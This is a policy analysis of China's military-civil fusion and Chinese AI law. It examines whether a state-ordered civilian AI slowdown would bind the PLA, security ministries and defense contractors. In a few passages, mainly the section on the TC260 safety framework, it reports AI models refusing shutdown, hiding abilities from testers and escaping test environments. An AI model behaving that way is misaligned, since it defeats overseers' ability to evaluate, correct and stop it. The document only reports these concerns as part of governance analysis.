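# Military-civil fusion and whether a civilian AI slowdown in China would reach its military

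## How China joins and separates civilian and military AI

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's strategy of joining the civilian and defense economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, stands to gain most from it. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, while the companies that build China's best AI answer to civilian regulators. The strategy therefore bears on whether China's military would slow its AI work if the country slowed its AI companies, a question that came under active discussion in 2026.

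If Beijing ordered Chinese companies to stop training AI models larger than the ones they already have, and the companies complied, foreigners could more or less see it, because no larger models would appear. If Washington then asked whether the PLA had stopped too, a Chinese official could truthfully reply that the order covers every AI company in the country, which would tell Washington little about the army. An army laboratory might be training its own model under separate orders. Or the army might have no such model and no means of building one because it had counted on the companies to supply it, in which case the order would hold the army back too, even without mentioning it.

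China has not ordered a civilian AI slowdown, and Beijing has rejected calls for one, so any claim about the effects of a Chinese pause is hypothetical. Few authors have directly addressed how a pause would affect the military. Most of the evidence comes from work on procurement and export controls, and conclusions about a pause have to be inferred from it. More is known about how China's civilian and military AI sectors are connected, and much of the answer depends on that connection.

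### Fusion from Deng to Xi

The policy began as a way to help the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合), which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Arms plants began making motorcycles and refrigerators. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou write in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that Deng also hoped to make the defense sector more efficient. After further reforms, then-president Hu Jintao introduced the current term, military-civil fusion (军民融合), in 2007.

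Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a pillar of defense policy. He declared it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the party created a central commission for it with Xi as chair. The goal is an "integrated national strategic system" in which military, technological and economic strength reinforce one another. According to McFaul and colleagues, Beijing wants two things from fusion. The first is technology transfer, since closer ties should let the PLA draw on the whole of China's economy. The second is competition, since civilian firms that bid for defense contracts put pressure on arms makers with a long record of inefficiency. Procurement reforms over the past decade have pursued the second aim with mixed success.

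Deng wanted arms makers to serve the civilian economy, but Xi wants help to flow mainly the other way, from the civilian economy to the military. This matters a good deal for AI because Xi has urged the PLA to speed up its "intelligentization" (智能化), the development of AI and other new technologies for future wars, and the companies that know most about building large models are civilian.

Military-civil fusion works mostly through incentives, not a standing order for every Chinese company to serve the army. A supplier that carries out one public contract well can get access to invitation-only work, profit margins are often better than in the civilian market, and registered military suppliers receive subsidies and some prestige. The government would have little need to offer these incentives if companies had no choice, and in ordinary times a company can decline to bid. The state does hold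 compulsory powers in reserve. A 2010 law on defense mobilization allows it to requisition civilian resources, and the 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations and citizens to support intelligence work.

In recent years Chinese officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear and find that the policy's goals have not changed. Foreign attention is a plausible reason. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support the strategy, and by then American sanctions regularly cited it. Counting mentions of the term would probably give the false impression that Beijing had abandoned the policy.

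### Two chains of command

Several civilian ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, share responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, the National Development and Reform Commission steers large investments such as data centers, and the Ministry of Science and Technology manages research policy. AI companies deal most closely with another regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers generative AI services before they open to the public. It is both a state agency and the working office of a party commission on cyberspace, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. An order to stop large training runs would most likely come from some combination of these bodies.

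None of them commands the PLA, which takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a party and state body that Xi chairs. The commission makes rules for the forces, and its departments buy military equipment and direct military research. The Ministry of National Defense, which is under the State Council, deals mainly with foreign militaries and the public and commands no troops.

In the Chinese bureaucracy, a body cannot give binding orders to another of equal or higher rank. The Central Military Commission has the same rank as the State Council and outranks every ministry, so a civilian order on AI would not bind the PLA without the commission's consent. In 2023 the State Council and the commission jointly issued regulations on drone flights, which neither could have done alone because the military controls much of China's airspace. A joint order on AI training would not be unusual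 in Chinese law.

China's security services are hard to classify as civilian or military. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. Both formally belong to the State Council, but in practice a party commission on political and legal affairs supervises them. The AI regulators have the same rank as the two ministries, so they cannot give them orders. Both ministries have obvious uses for powerful models, including hacking and surveillance. If Washington asked only about "the military", an honest answer could leave them out.

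All these lines of authority lead to the party leadership. Xi is general secretary of the party, chairman of the Central Military Commission and president of the state, and one decision at the top could stop AI work in the companies, the army and the intelligence services on the same day. Companies would have to be told more or less openly what they may not do, but an instruction to a military laboratory would normally be secret. The lack of a published order to the PLA would therefore not prove that the PLA was free to continue, and if Beijing said such an order existed, foreigners would find that hard to check.

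### Companies, laboratories and universities

The best-known Chinese developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, builds the Qwen models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot makes the Kimi models. All four have published leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and adapt. Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that analysts at JPMorgan place Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 "close to the US capability frontier". A civilian slowdown, meaning a state-ordered or state-backed limit on companies' frontier work, would affect firms like these first.

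Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, runs large computing clusters and has trained language models with industrial partners, but it depends on public sponsors rather than product sales. An order written for "companies" would not cover it unless the drafters added it.

The line between civilian and military control is less clear for universities and arms makers. The Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of universities with close links to the defense sector, come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also one of the bodies likely to draft a slowdown order. The big arms groups, including China Electronics Technology Group Corporation and the gun and tank maker NORINCO, belong to the State Council's commission for state assets. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the Central Military Commission, yet it designed the Tianhe-2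 supercomputer, which went to a center in Guangzhou that serves civilian users. A State Council order could therefore bind many institutions that do weapons work, if its drafters wished, but would still leave out some whose machines civilians use. The Seven Sons, the state arms groups and affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the PLA's top suppliers of AI in CSET's data, although most of the repeat suppliers report no state ownership.

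### What a slowdown could limit

People who call for an AI slowdown do not always mean the same thing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anton Leicht notes that the industry has not yet agreed on what "paced" development would be. The definition might depend on what models can do, on how companies allocate their processing power, or on how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. To judge whether a slowdown would reach the military, it helps to sort the possibilities by what the state would forbid. The four main candidates are public release, commercial service, large training runs and total compute.

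The mildest form of slowdown is a limit on public release, under which a company may train any model but may not publish it. In China this would also affect the military, because a PLA institute can currently download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without asking permission. A ban on release would prevent this for new models but not for those already in circulation, and the company could still supply an unpublished model to a military customer privately.

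A limit on commercial service bars a company from selling access to a new model, whether through an app or through other firms' software. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed something close to this, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may deploy new AI capabilities. Such a limit affects research only indirectly, through lost revenue, and would most affect developers without a rich parent company or state funding. Its effect would also depend on the wording, because a rule about services to the public might not cover a private contract with an army research institute.

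Large training runs are what most people have in mind when they speak of a pause. Amodei has described a voluntary example, which Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*: Anthropic had meant to begin the first stage of training its next leading model in November 2026 and moved the start to January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more, partly to tighten security around its models. A state would have to draw a line, and the usual measure is the number of calculations in a run. A common rule of thumb puts this at six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives

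6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

European Union law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese ban at that threshold would have allowed Kimi K2. Some 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could finish a training run the size of Kimi K2's in about six weeks. Frontier training in late 2026 takes far more computation, but a hidden program of roughly this modest size could still produce a respectable model by the previous year's standard. A developer can also improve a model without crossing the threshold, for instance by distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger model.

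A limit on total compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is the broadest of the four. It would restrict large training runs, the many small experiments that precede them, and service to customers. It is also the only one that a government could apply to data centers and their chips without first deciding who counts as a developer. That makes it the easiest to extend to military users in principle, but perhaps the hardest to get agreement on, because the PLA would have to admit inspectors or at least declare its machines.

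### Reach in law and in practice

A civilian AI slowdown could reach the military legally or practically. It has legal reach if its rules apply to military and security bodies, and practical reach if it holds back military AI even where its rules do not apply. A ban on public release that binds only companies has no legal reach into the PLA, but it has some practical reach because PLA institutes would lose their supply of new open-weight models. A joint order from the State Council and the Central Military Commission would have full legal reach. It might still not change a classified program, one whose existence, budget or results are state secrets, if nobody with the right clearance enforced it.

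Whether an AI rule legally covers the military depends on its text and on who signs it. AI rules often exempt defense and security work, through an explicit clause or sometimes just by not mentioning it. Given the division of authority described above, not mentioning it is the easy course for a Chinese ministry.

Practical reach is harder to determine because strong fusion could either increase or reduce it. If the PLA gets most of its advanced AI from the companies, a halt there would cut off its main supply. But the same close ties would help a determined PLA get around the halt by taking over the idle chips, hiring the idle engineers, or commissioning the forbidden model as a defense project. If fusion works badly and the PLA relies on its own institutes, the halt would affect it little, though it would also find the companies' resources harder to absorb. Evidence of how strong fusion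 is therefore does not by itself show whether a civilian pause would restrain the military. One would also need to know how quickly the PLA could replace what it had been buying, and whose computers it would use.

The public record is a poor guide to how much China's defense sector buys. CSET's study relies on contract notices that the PLA chose to publish, and McFaul and colleagues write that it "almost certainly underestimates" the total.

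### Beijing's answer to the calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Beijing rejected the proposed slowdown within days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned on September 14 against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry saw the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

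In the essay, Amodei combined the plea for restraint with a request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and stop Chinese firms from renting data centers abroad. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, fairly objected that Amodei accepted the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Others doubted that the slowdown was meant seriously. Qi quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "No company will actually slow down." On that view, the American companies wanted their rivals to stop while they continued. An American official would have much the same suspicion of a Chinese pause that exempted the PLA.

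These statements all come from ministries and a party newspaper, so they give the official line and show little of the range of Chinese opinion. The American government's position was hardly warmer. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, and President Trump had shown no interest in pacing. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, attributes the Chinese refusal to current geopolitics. He thinks it "may well change" once Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, but so far there has been little public movement to support that forecast.

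The refusal became more detailed after November 30, when Amodei and Altman each published a further essay and disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work. Two days later, senior Chinese advisers replied at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," according to Faisal, who draws on the South China Morning Post. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He suggested treating AI safety like civil aviation, with strict requirements for companies and room for innovation. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, was more worried. He warned that the leading developers might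 not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

Gao's and Gong's proposals have different implications for military AI, though neither man seems to have raised the question. Gao's test depends on what a system does, not who owns it, so a military system could fail it as easily as a commercial one. Gong's comparison, taken literally, would exempt military systems. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service.

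### The dialogue with Washington

Beijing rejected a slowdown but agreed to talk about risk. In September 2026, the two governments discussed AI for the first time in their economic and trade consultations, at the eighth round, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promises it "in November 2026". Neither government specified which incidents would count. Berkowitz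 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Several signs suggest that the working dialogue leaves military AI aside. It began inside a trade mechanism, and the American official most closely involved is the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At the September summit the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists this separately from the AI channel. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, talked to people close to the negotiations. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes three directions for the November dialogue, none of them military: common grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping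 control, and a place for AI within wider exchanges that would give other countries a voice. A model that escaped from a PLA laboratory would seem to fit the second, but the two sides had not settled details such as whether anyone would have to report it.

Bessent, on the American side, gave a slightly broader description. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release is again a matter for companies, and a military model may never be released.

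Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain "always" under human control, with no reference to military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since control over AI in general includes control over military AI, but only the American one includes a specific commitment for the PLA. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans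 should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new pledge would work.

Even on Bessent's reading, the pledge concerns the use of AI in military operations. It doesn't limit what the PLA may develop, how large a model it may train or how many chips it may run. A military laboratory could therefore keep developing AI without breaking the pledge, even while a pause stopped companies from doing so. Such a pledge is much easier to make than a commitment to slow development.

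Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers, and the meeting also left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether the working dialogue held its promised November session separately from the leaders' meeting. On November 24, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, with a caption that still listed the next round as due that month. Abiri suggested that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

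## The case that a civilian pause would leave military research free

None of these talks has limited what the PLA may develop, and there are good reasons to expect that a Chinese pause would not do so either. The civilian agencies that would write the order have no authority over the PLA. Their existing rules do not cover research or military work, so a new order would probably not cover them either. And a government that fears losing a contest with the United States has more reason to exempt its armed forces than to exempt anyone else. If all of this holds, a pause would stop DeepSeek and Alibaba while a PLA institute with enough chips kept training models.

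The Central Military Commission outranks the ministries, which largely settles the question of authority. The claim about existing rules is correct, but the rules leave out so much that they are a weaker precedent than they first appear.

### Rules for services to the public

The main binding rules for Chinese chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, according to the English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The article excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland)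 public".

The measures apply to a company only once it offers a model to the public, through an app or an API that other firms' software can call. A company can train a model of any size and use it internally without being subject to them.

Regulators added the exclusion to help industry. Their first draft, in April 2023, covered more, and they narrowed it after a public consultation. The list of excluded bodies does not mention the armed forces, and the drafters may not have had them in mind. A PLA laboratory falls outside the measures because, like a bank's research department, it does not offer services to the public.

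The precedent is weaker than it looks because the measures leave out private training by companies just as completely as training by the army. Article 7 does require service providers to train their models on data that comes from lawful sources and respects copyright and privacy. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn a provider, criticize it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service, but none of these steps stops a training run. The national safety standard in force since November 2025, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), likewise sets requirements for generative AI "services".

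A pause on large training runs would therefore need a new rule, and its drafters would have to drop the distinction between public services and everything else. They would then find nothing in the 2023 text to help them decide whether to include the PLA.

### Military data and military networks

Two broader laws explicitly address the military. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers the collection, storage, use and processing of data in mainland China. The definition in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, is broad enough to include preparing training data for a model. Article 54 leaves the regulation of military data to the Central Military Commission, which is to write its own measures "in accordance with this Law", according to the copy on the Cyber Policy Portal.

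The Cybersecurity Law contains a similar clause. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates Article 79 of the version in force since January 2026 as "The Central Military Commission shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks." The law treats almost any system of connected computers as a network, so a PLA training cluster would come under this clause. The 2025 amendment added an article on AI and kept the military clause. The new article mostly promises state support for algorithms, training data and computing power. It also calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but gives no agency the power to cap the size of a model.

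Both clauses leave the commission to write the rules for military systems, so neither is strictly an exemption. Foreign AI laws, by contrast, often leave military systems out altogether. The commission could copy the civilian rules, write looser ones, or write rules that no outsider ever sees. Both laws are about protecting data from theft and networks from intrusion, and have little to do with how capable a model may become. Still, Chinese legislators have given the military part of a general digital law to the commission before, and would probably do so again in a law that limited AI training.

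However, the phrase "in accordance with this Law" implies that a statute can set terms that the commission must follow. On paper, laws passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, rank above the regulations of both the State Council and the Central Military Commission. A statute, unlike a ministry's order, could set one training limit for the whole country and require the commission to apply it to the armed forces.

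Secrecy is a separate matter from military command. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who runs a network that holds state secrets to obey the secrecy laws "in addition to complying with this Law", so a civilian institute with a classified program remains subject to the ordinary rules. Its regulators would have jurisdiction, but they would need inspectors with security clearances to enforce those rules.

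### The safety framework and the planned AI law

The newest Chinese document on AI risk comes closer to regulating research. On September 14, 2026, the day the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei, the national standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration guided the committee, which worked with companies and research bodies, including two institutes that specialize in cyberspace policy and data. The announcement names no military body.

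TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users, and includes guidelines for model research and development. It grades risk by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Ownership is not among these criteria, so a PLA model could rank as high as a commercial one. The framework also describes dangers that don't depend on who owns a model. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems, and warns that self-improving AI may outrun human foresight and control.

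The framework divides responsibilities among civilian bodies and is not a rule for the army. None of its section headings concerns the armed forces. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that government departments are to improve rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies build safety into every stage from design to retirement. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) classifies the first version as applying mainly to "the private sector, rather than the government".

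In any case, the framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can hold up against companies, in a state television interview carried by 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). It is also not a natural basis for a pause, because its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority. Even the testing of civilian models has gaps. CNR quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center, as saying that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

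In August 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft AI law built around a more promising instrument, a "negative list" of restricted AI work. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, explained in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) that listed items would need a government permit "before being developed or released". A government could use such a list to pause frontier training by listing models above a certain size and granting no permits.

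The permit would attach to the technology, which makes it easier to imagine covering military developers as well. But a civilian office could not license a PLA institute unless the Central Military Commission agreed. The draft would also have required a yearly report on each foundation model (a large general-purpose model) from an independent body with mostly outside members, which would be hard to do for a model whose existence is secret. The draft also has no official standing. Scholars wrote a draft privacy law in 2005, and little of it survived into the law that China enacted in 2021.

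China has not yet passed the official AI law that the State Council announced in 2023. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a China Daily interview with two legal scholars, describes a strategy of passing rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law "once the necessary conditions are in place". The priorities for the next three to five years include the flow of data and computing power, stronger legal backing for algorithm registration, and liability for harm. The list includes neither military AI nor a cap on training.

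The legislature's recent work fits that order. In August 2026 it considered a chapter on autonomous vehicles for the road traffic law and revisions to the National Defense Mobilization Law that cover the collection and use of data, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). In November it ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The scope of the comprehensive law is still undecided, and legislators could easily include or omit a sentence on the military.

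### One pause and five institutions

If the seven agencies behind the 2023 measures announced a one-year pause on models more capable than those already on the market, and used only their current powers, their best tool would be Article 17. It requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which includes any popular chatbot. The agencies could pause new services by declining to complete these steps.

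DeepSeek would have to keep its next model out of its app and public API under Article 2 of the measures, read with the definition of a provider in Article 22. It could still train the model, use it internally and prepare for the end of the pause. It is less clear whether DeepSeek could post the model's parameters for download, because the measures regulate services, and a file that people, including PLA engineers, run on their own machines is arguably not a service.

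Peng Cheng Laboratory would be in the same position if it offered a chatbot to the public, because state ownership makes no difference under Article 2. If the lab kept its models for research, the exclusion for research institutions would apply and the measures would not slow it. Its government sponsors could still cut off its funding or tell it to stop, but they would be acting as sponsors, not under the AI rules.

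A defense university such as Beihang in Beijing, one of the Seven Sons, would benefit from the same exclusion, which names educational institutions. Classified work there would also come under the secrecy laws, which add duties without removing the civilian ones. Beihang's parent, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, signed the 2023 measures and could tell the university to observe the pause in its laboratories. The ministry could not tell the National University of Defense Technology to do so, because that university belongs to the commission.

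A private company that adapts language models for the army under contract has the same duties as DeepSeek for any chatbot it offers to consumers. Its work for the army is probably outside the measures, because a closed system for one military customer is not a service to the public. If the company trains the model in its own data center, the ordinary Cybersecurity Law governs the data center's network. If it installs the model on a PLA network, Article 79 puts the security of that network under the commission's rules, and Article 54 of the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The company could therefore comply fully with the pause in its consumer business while the same engineers built a stronger model for the army.

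The pause would not apply at all to a PLA institute, such as one within the Academy of Military Sciences. Such an institute provides no public service, none of the seven agencies can command it, and the two general laws leave its data and networks to the commission. The commission may have internal rules on AI that would restrict the institute's work, but an announcement by civilian agencies would not trigger them.

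A pause that relied on China's current rules would restrict companies only when they sell their products. The army and DeepSeek could both keep training models. These rules do little to restrict anyone's research, so they don't prove that the military has a special loophole, as some people claim.

A stronger order would create a gap between civilian and military research. If the State Council barred every organization under its authority from training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, DeepSeek, Peng Cheng and Beihang would all have to stop such runs. The contractor would too, at least in its own data center, unless the order exempted defense contracts. The PLA institute could continue. The more a civilian order restricts research, the more the army benefits from its legal freedom, and the harder the army's suppliers would press for an exemption.

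### The police and the intelligence service

The clauses that favor the Central Military Commission do not mention the Ministry of Public Security or the Ministry of State Security. On paper, both ministries must follow the data and cybersecurity laws like other state bodies, but these laws also make them regulators. Article 6 of the Data Security Law gives both of them supervisory duties. Under Article 35, organizations must cooperate when either ministry lawfully seeks data to protect national security or investigate crime. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give both ministries "technical support and assistance".

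The Ministry of Public Security signed the 2023 measures and would help enforce a pause based on them. The pause would not cover the ministry's own use of AI, such as searching surveillance footage, because a police database is not a service offered to the public. The Ministry of State Security did not sign the measures. Its internal research falls outside them for the same reason, and they would not require it to disclose that research to the civilian regulators.

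A company's duty to assist would continue during a pause. "Technical support" was probably never meant to include training a model that other rules forbid, but the law's purposes are broad, and few Chinese companies would want to dispute this with the intelligence service.

The ministries are easier to include than the PLA in one respect, because a State Council order to all state bodies would cover them without the commission's signature. But enforcement would be weak. When a state agency neglects the security of its own network, Article 72 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves correction to its superiors or to "the relevant agency". Under a pause built on the same model, the intelligence service would answer mainly to its own chain of command. An order that covered the PLA but omitted the ministries would also leave a convenient place to hide a program, particularly one for hacking.

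### Beijing's motive for an exemption

The outcome described so far is what would happen if China's top leaders did not intervene. Whether they would want to exempt the military from a pause depends a good deal on why they had agreed to it.

If Beijing accepted a pause as part of a bargain with Washington, it would have strong reasons to exempt military research. Restraint by companies would be visible abroad and earn diplomatic credit, while restraint in military laboratories would earn less credit and do China more harm if the Americans were cheating. Companies can also recover from a lost year of sales more easily than an army can recover from a weakness that an enemy has already exploited.

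China's stated position on military AI leaves room for military research to continue during a civilian pause. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China urged states, above all great powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In the same sentence, it accepted that they would develop legitimate defense capabilities. Beijing could justify almost any military AI program as legitimate defense, especially if it believed it was behind.

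Beijing would have less motive to exempt military research if Chinese leaders had come to fear the technology itself. The change of heart that Scott Singer thinks possible would be of this kind. A model that deceives its testers is no safer in an army laboratory, and it may be closer to weapons there. The party also has its own reason to worry about AI that disobeys orders in the PLA, since its hold on power depends on the army's obedience. Leaders who fear the technology might still exempt the military, because they can also fear losing a race and may trust a disciplined military laboratory more than a startup. The premise that Beijing would want the exemption is therefore plausible for most pauses one can imagine it accepting in 2026, but it is a guess about the leadership's reasoning that the texts cannot confirm.

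### One party above both

The main objection to this argument is that the boundary between ministries and army matters little when one party commands both. The party drew much of that boundary itself. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, an entry on the legislation-tracking website NPC Observer, lists the office of the party's cyberspace commission among the principal drafters of the law, which leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission. Article 3 of the law places all cybersecurity work under party leadership. Article 5 of the Data Security Law gives national policy on data security to a central leading body for national security, a party commission that Xi also chairs. Officials who wanted one pause for companies, the military and intelligence agencies could therefore use an existing party channel.

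The party has used this power against the army's interests before. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, then party leader, publicly ordered the PLA, the paramilitary police, and the law-enforcement and security organs to give up their lucrative businesses. The PLA shed most of its companies within a few years. But military units went on renting out property and selling hospital services to civilians, and Xi had to order an end to these "paid services" from 2015 onward. A common order is clearly possible in China, but full compliance with this one took about two decades, even though outsiders could see some of the businesses, such as hotels.

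Defenders of the original argument can accept all this and reply that the army's part of an order on AI could be a classified instruction to a few commanders. Neither Article 54 of the Data Security Law nor Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the Central Military Commission to publish its rules. Xi could later secretly release the whole PLA or a single institute from the pause, while the public order still bound companies. Chinese diplomats might never learn of the change and could keep assuring Washington in good faith that the pause covered everyone.

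The reply shows that the restraint on military research would last only as long as a very few people wanted it to, and that they could lift it without first amending any public text. It does not prove that the army would be free, because a secret order still restrains a laboratory for as long as its commanders obey it.

Beijing could make its promise harder to break. The State Council and the Central Military Commission could publish a joint order, as they did for drones, or the legislature could pass a statute that named the PLA and both security ministries. A treaty would go further, because it would bind the whole Chinese state, including the army. With any of these on record, a leader who wanted to break the promise would have to tell more people to ignore a written rule. Beijing could still make a secret exception.

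## The case that slowing the companies would slow the military

A pause that did not legally bind the PLA could still slow it, because its units seem to get their best models by adapting ones that companies build. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped producing better models, PLA institutes would eventually have nothing better to adapt.

McFaul and Bresnick of CSET made a similar argument about American chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. It was published in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss a package of export-control bills. To their knowledge, China's most capable models come from its leading commercial laboratories, not the government. PLA units have published requests to use those models. They argue that denying chips to the laboratories should therefore slow the laboratories down and "ultimately also hamper"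 the PLA's use of advanced AI.

They do not discuss a pause, so applying their argument to one that Beijing itself ordered is an inference. A pause would do more than a chip shortage in one respect, because a company short of chips can look for more efficient ways to train, as DeepSeek has done, while a company under a training ban could not use them. But a pause on companies would not stop the PLA from acquiring American chips for itself, which export controls aim to prevent. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units trying to do this. In July 2024, for example, one unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 processors. A pause would also leave many of the chips already in China less heavily used.

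Civilian developers, rather than the military, probably build China's best AI models. In its 2025 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon credited China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" with the advances in language models that had narrowed the American lead, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Outsiders cannot rule out a better model in a secret military laboratory. The army's procurement notices are some evidence against one, since a unit with access to a better in-house model would have little reason to specify DeepSeek for a command system. But the units that publish notices may not have access to a secret laboratory's models.

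### What the PLA has asked for

The largest body of evidence comes from Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which are notices inviting suppliers to bid, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger collection, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes data labeling, virtual reality equipment and self-driving vehicles.

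Some of the requests clearly call for large language models. One unit wanted a system to gather "cognitive domain information" from the internet, apparently to work out how to influence particular people. Another wanted a language model to monitor online data for early signs of an epidemic. A third wanted to combine several "large foundation models" to process news and government sources in text, speech and video. The collection also includes many requests unrelated to language models, such as software to detect submarines in sonar recordings.

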